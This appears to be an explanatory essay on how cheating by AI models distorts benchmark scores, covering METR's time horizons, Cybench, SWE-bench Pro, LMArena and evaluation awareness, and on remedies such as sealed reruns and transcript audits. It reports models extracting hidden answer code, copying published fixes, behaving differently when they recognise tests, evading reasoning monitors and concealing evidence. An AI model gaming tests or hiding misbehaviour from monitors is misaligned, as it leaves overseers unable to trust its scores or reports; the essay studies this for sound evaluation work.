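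Some exploits get a broken program accepted, while others produce a working program that the model copied from a published solution. The tests correctly accept the copy, as would an expert who saw only the finished program, but the score doesn't show that the model could have solved the problem itself. It therefore matters whether the score is meant to measure what the model passed by any means, what it solved within the rules, or what it could have solved without a shortcut.

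### METR's three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to choose between these meanings in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, so, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, a long horizon doesn't mean that the model can run for that long. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures:

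P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6-Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

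| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which measures how well the model does when only legitimate solutions earn credit. This probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. But any cheating METR missed still counts as success, so even 11.3 hours isn't a guaranteed minimum.

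Dropping the runs would be fair if the model cheated as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't, but nobody knows whether it did. The rule also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

If cheating counts as success, the score measures what the model can get past the scoring program, including its skill at finding exploits. The estimate of over 270 hours is far outside the range METR considers reliable for its tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

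With so few long tasks, a modest change in the success rate can change the horizon greatly. Suppose a model completes 88% of one-hour tasks and 62% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 16 hours. If counting its cheating as success raises the two rates to 90% and 80%, the curve crosses 50% at about 280 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of its three numbers robust. The intervals cover chance variation but not the choice of rule, and METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. Using other evidence is the right response to an undercut score, although some of this evidence came from the company whose model was being tested. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post,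 but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Cheated passes on Cybench

Removing every cheated pass can lower a score too far. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string. The models could search the web, where people had published solutions to these challenges. With no instruction about cheating, the models had an average pass rate of 41.5%. It fell to 26.1% when the researchers excluded every pass with signs of cheating, which mostly meant searching for published solutions.

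The researchers treat the difference as inflation and say cheating raised some scores as much as fivefold. But when they repeated the challenges with an instruction not to look up solutions or probe the test system, the average rate of clean passes rose to 36.0%. Among the 21 models with usable results in both conditions, clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Many of the models that had looked up a solution could evidently have solved the challenge without it.

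| Model | All passes, no instruction | Clean passes, no instruction | Clean passes when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 | 2 | 6 |

These are four of the five models with the most inflated scores by the researchers' measure. The fifth, Grok 4.20, mostly stopped without attempting the challenges when told not to cheat. Each of the four had a raw total within one pass of its later clean result, while its clean count in the original run was at least four passes below that result. A single model's result can vary by about four challenges by chance, so the total for all 21 models is stronger evidence than any one row.

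The audit's broad definition of cheating also makes 26.1% look more like a lower bound than a corrected score. The audit counted a search that named the original competition as cheating even if it found nothing useful, and no rule forbade searching in the condition that produced the 26.1%. An earlier audit found cheating in only 3.4% of successful Cybench runs, compared with 37.1% in this one. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their broader definition and to running the models without any warning.

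The floor would be too high if the audit missed much cheating. An LLM judge read each transcript first, but the researchers found that it overlooked signs of cheating in long ones. They added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, a second review by the judge and a human review of unresolved cases. They did not measure the full procedure's error rate.

### Copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro

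Roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The benchmark also uses real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so a model may be able to find the official fix. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve found that in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had taken the fix from project history left in the test environment.

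In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a much higher rate for a newer model. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and has its own model in the comparison. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web. Cursor then removed the project history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

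If Cursor had counted the copied passes as failures, the score would have been about 32%, 41 points below the sealed run. The model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without copying. Datacurve had also caught Opus 4.6 copying, but its score fell by less than a point in the sealed run, perhaps because it copied mostly on tasks it could solve anyway.

The sealed score is also imperfect. Blocking the web can remove legitimate help, such as documentation, and sealing the environment doesn't stop a model from using fixes it memorised in training. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a separate repair of the benchmark, offers independent evidence that the leak matters. In that repair, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, though the project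 also revised 102 tasks.

Copying can reorder models as well as raise their scores. Cursor compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test. When Cursor sealed the environment, its own model, Composer 2.5, dropped from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from 15th to eighth. The error was unequal because the models differed in how often they found and used the leak.

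Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models cheat far more, but notes that GPT models don't show the same increase. AISI found no clear trend with capability across developers in its hacking tests, and neither did Kouremetis and colleagues. The Cursor figures therefore seem to reflect successive Claude models, and how Anthropic trained them, more than capable models in general. An evaluator can't predict a new model's cheating rate from its ability.

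### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

A developer can also raise its score by choosing which version of a model to submit. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, the site that runs Chatbot Arena. That score ranked second, but it came from what Meta's announcement called an experimental chat version, which differed from the model Meta released to the public. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

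Meta said it experiments with all kinds of custom variants and that this one, which it had optimised for chat, also performed well on LMArena. It denied training its models on test sets. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised for human preference, and changed its rules.

The voters chose the answers they preferred, so their votes measured the experimental model's appeal, but readers applied the result to another model. Estimating the voters' error rates could not have fixed that. Testing the released version did, because it measured that model directly. Even that test shows only which answers people prefer in a chat, and a developer can train a released model to please voters too.

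### When a model recognises the test

Safety tests put a model in a situation where it could do something harmful, such as deceive a user, and record how often it does. A low rate is good evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently, so a low rate in the test does not guarantee a low rate in ordinary use.

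Evidence that a model recognised a test is undercutting evidence, like the red light in Pollock's example, because a well-behaved model may also recognise the test and would have acted safely anyway. Suppose a reader thinks a model has an 80% chance of being safe in ordinary use. A safe model always passes the test, while an unsafe one always passes if it recognises the test and passes 10% of the time otherwise.

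| Chance that the model recognises the test | Chance that it is safe, after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 100% | 80% |

At worst, the reader's estimate returns to 80%. It would fall below that only if unsafe models were more likely than safe ones to recognise the test, which would need separate evidence.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests. Zvi argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. That goes further than the evidence, since it assumes the tests have become more misleading by more than the model has improved. The comparison does justify trusting the newer model's scores less than the older one's, but it doesn't show how much less.

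One could compare a model's behaviour in scenarios where it shows signs of recognising a test with its behaviour in the rest. If it misbehaved in 0.3% of the first group and 2% of the second, the overall rate would probably understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. But the second group may still include tests the model recognised without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of that reasoning in some tests, so the lack of any mention has become weaker evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

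METR found GPT-5.6-Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's detection of overt misbehaviour suggested that it would also detect worse tendencies. But catching a model that cheats openly is weak evidence that a developer would catch one that hides it, and METR itself mentions attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or just hiding its misbehaviour better.

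### What each remedy yields

Reading transcripts shows how a model got its answers, which the score can't show. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because in AISI's experiments, models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI uses an LLM monitor as well as human readers, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

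An auditor that reads transcripts is also an evaluator, so its results need the same correction. Suppose it flags 35 of 100 passes as cheated, and checks have shown that it catches 80% of cheated passes and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The Rogan–Gladen formula then estimates that 40 passes were cheated and 60 were honest. It doesn't estimate how many of the 40 cheated tasks the model could have solved honestly.

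ImpossibleBench includes tasks that no one can solve within the rules, so every pass on them is false. Such tasks let researchers measure specificity more directly when models may exploit the evaluator. Kouremetis and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench's finding that stricter instructions cut the cheating rate from over 85% to as little as 1%, so a cheating rate measured under one prompt can't be used to correct scores obtained under another.

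Reporting the score under several rules gives a range. In the two cases with a rerun, the result fell inside that range and closer to the raw score:

| Test | Cheated passes fail | Cheated passes count | Rerun with cheating blocked or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro (Jain) | 32% | 87% | 73% |
| Cybench average (Kouremetis and colleagues) | 26% | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol's time horizon (METR) | 11 hours | Over 270 hours | |

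Two cases are too few to justify a rule such as taking a point two-thirds of the way up the range. If both ends of the range lead to the same decision, the range is enough to decide. If a decision depends on whether GPT-5.6-Sol's horizon exceeds 100 hours, METR's numbers are a reason to withhold an answer.

Of these remedies, a rerun in a sealed environment comes closest to a corrected score on the same tasks, but it closes only the leaks that someone has found. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar sealed setup and warns that more powerful models may find other ways around it. Sealing works best when combined with transcript review. Poolside patched the leaking environments for its Laguna M.1 and XS.2 models, then had an LLM judge and people review the runs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says they found no significant reward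 hacking.

Fresh tests have no published solutions, at least until people publish some. They produce a valid new score but can't revise the old one, because the tasks are different. METR's November update of its time-horizon measurements added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Such a task has no published solution to copy and no scoring program to exploit, but its score depends on the judgment of a few people, whose error rates someone would have to measure.
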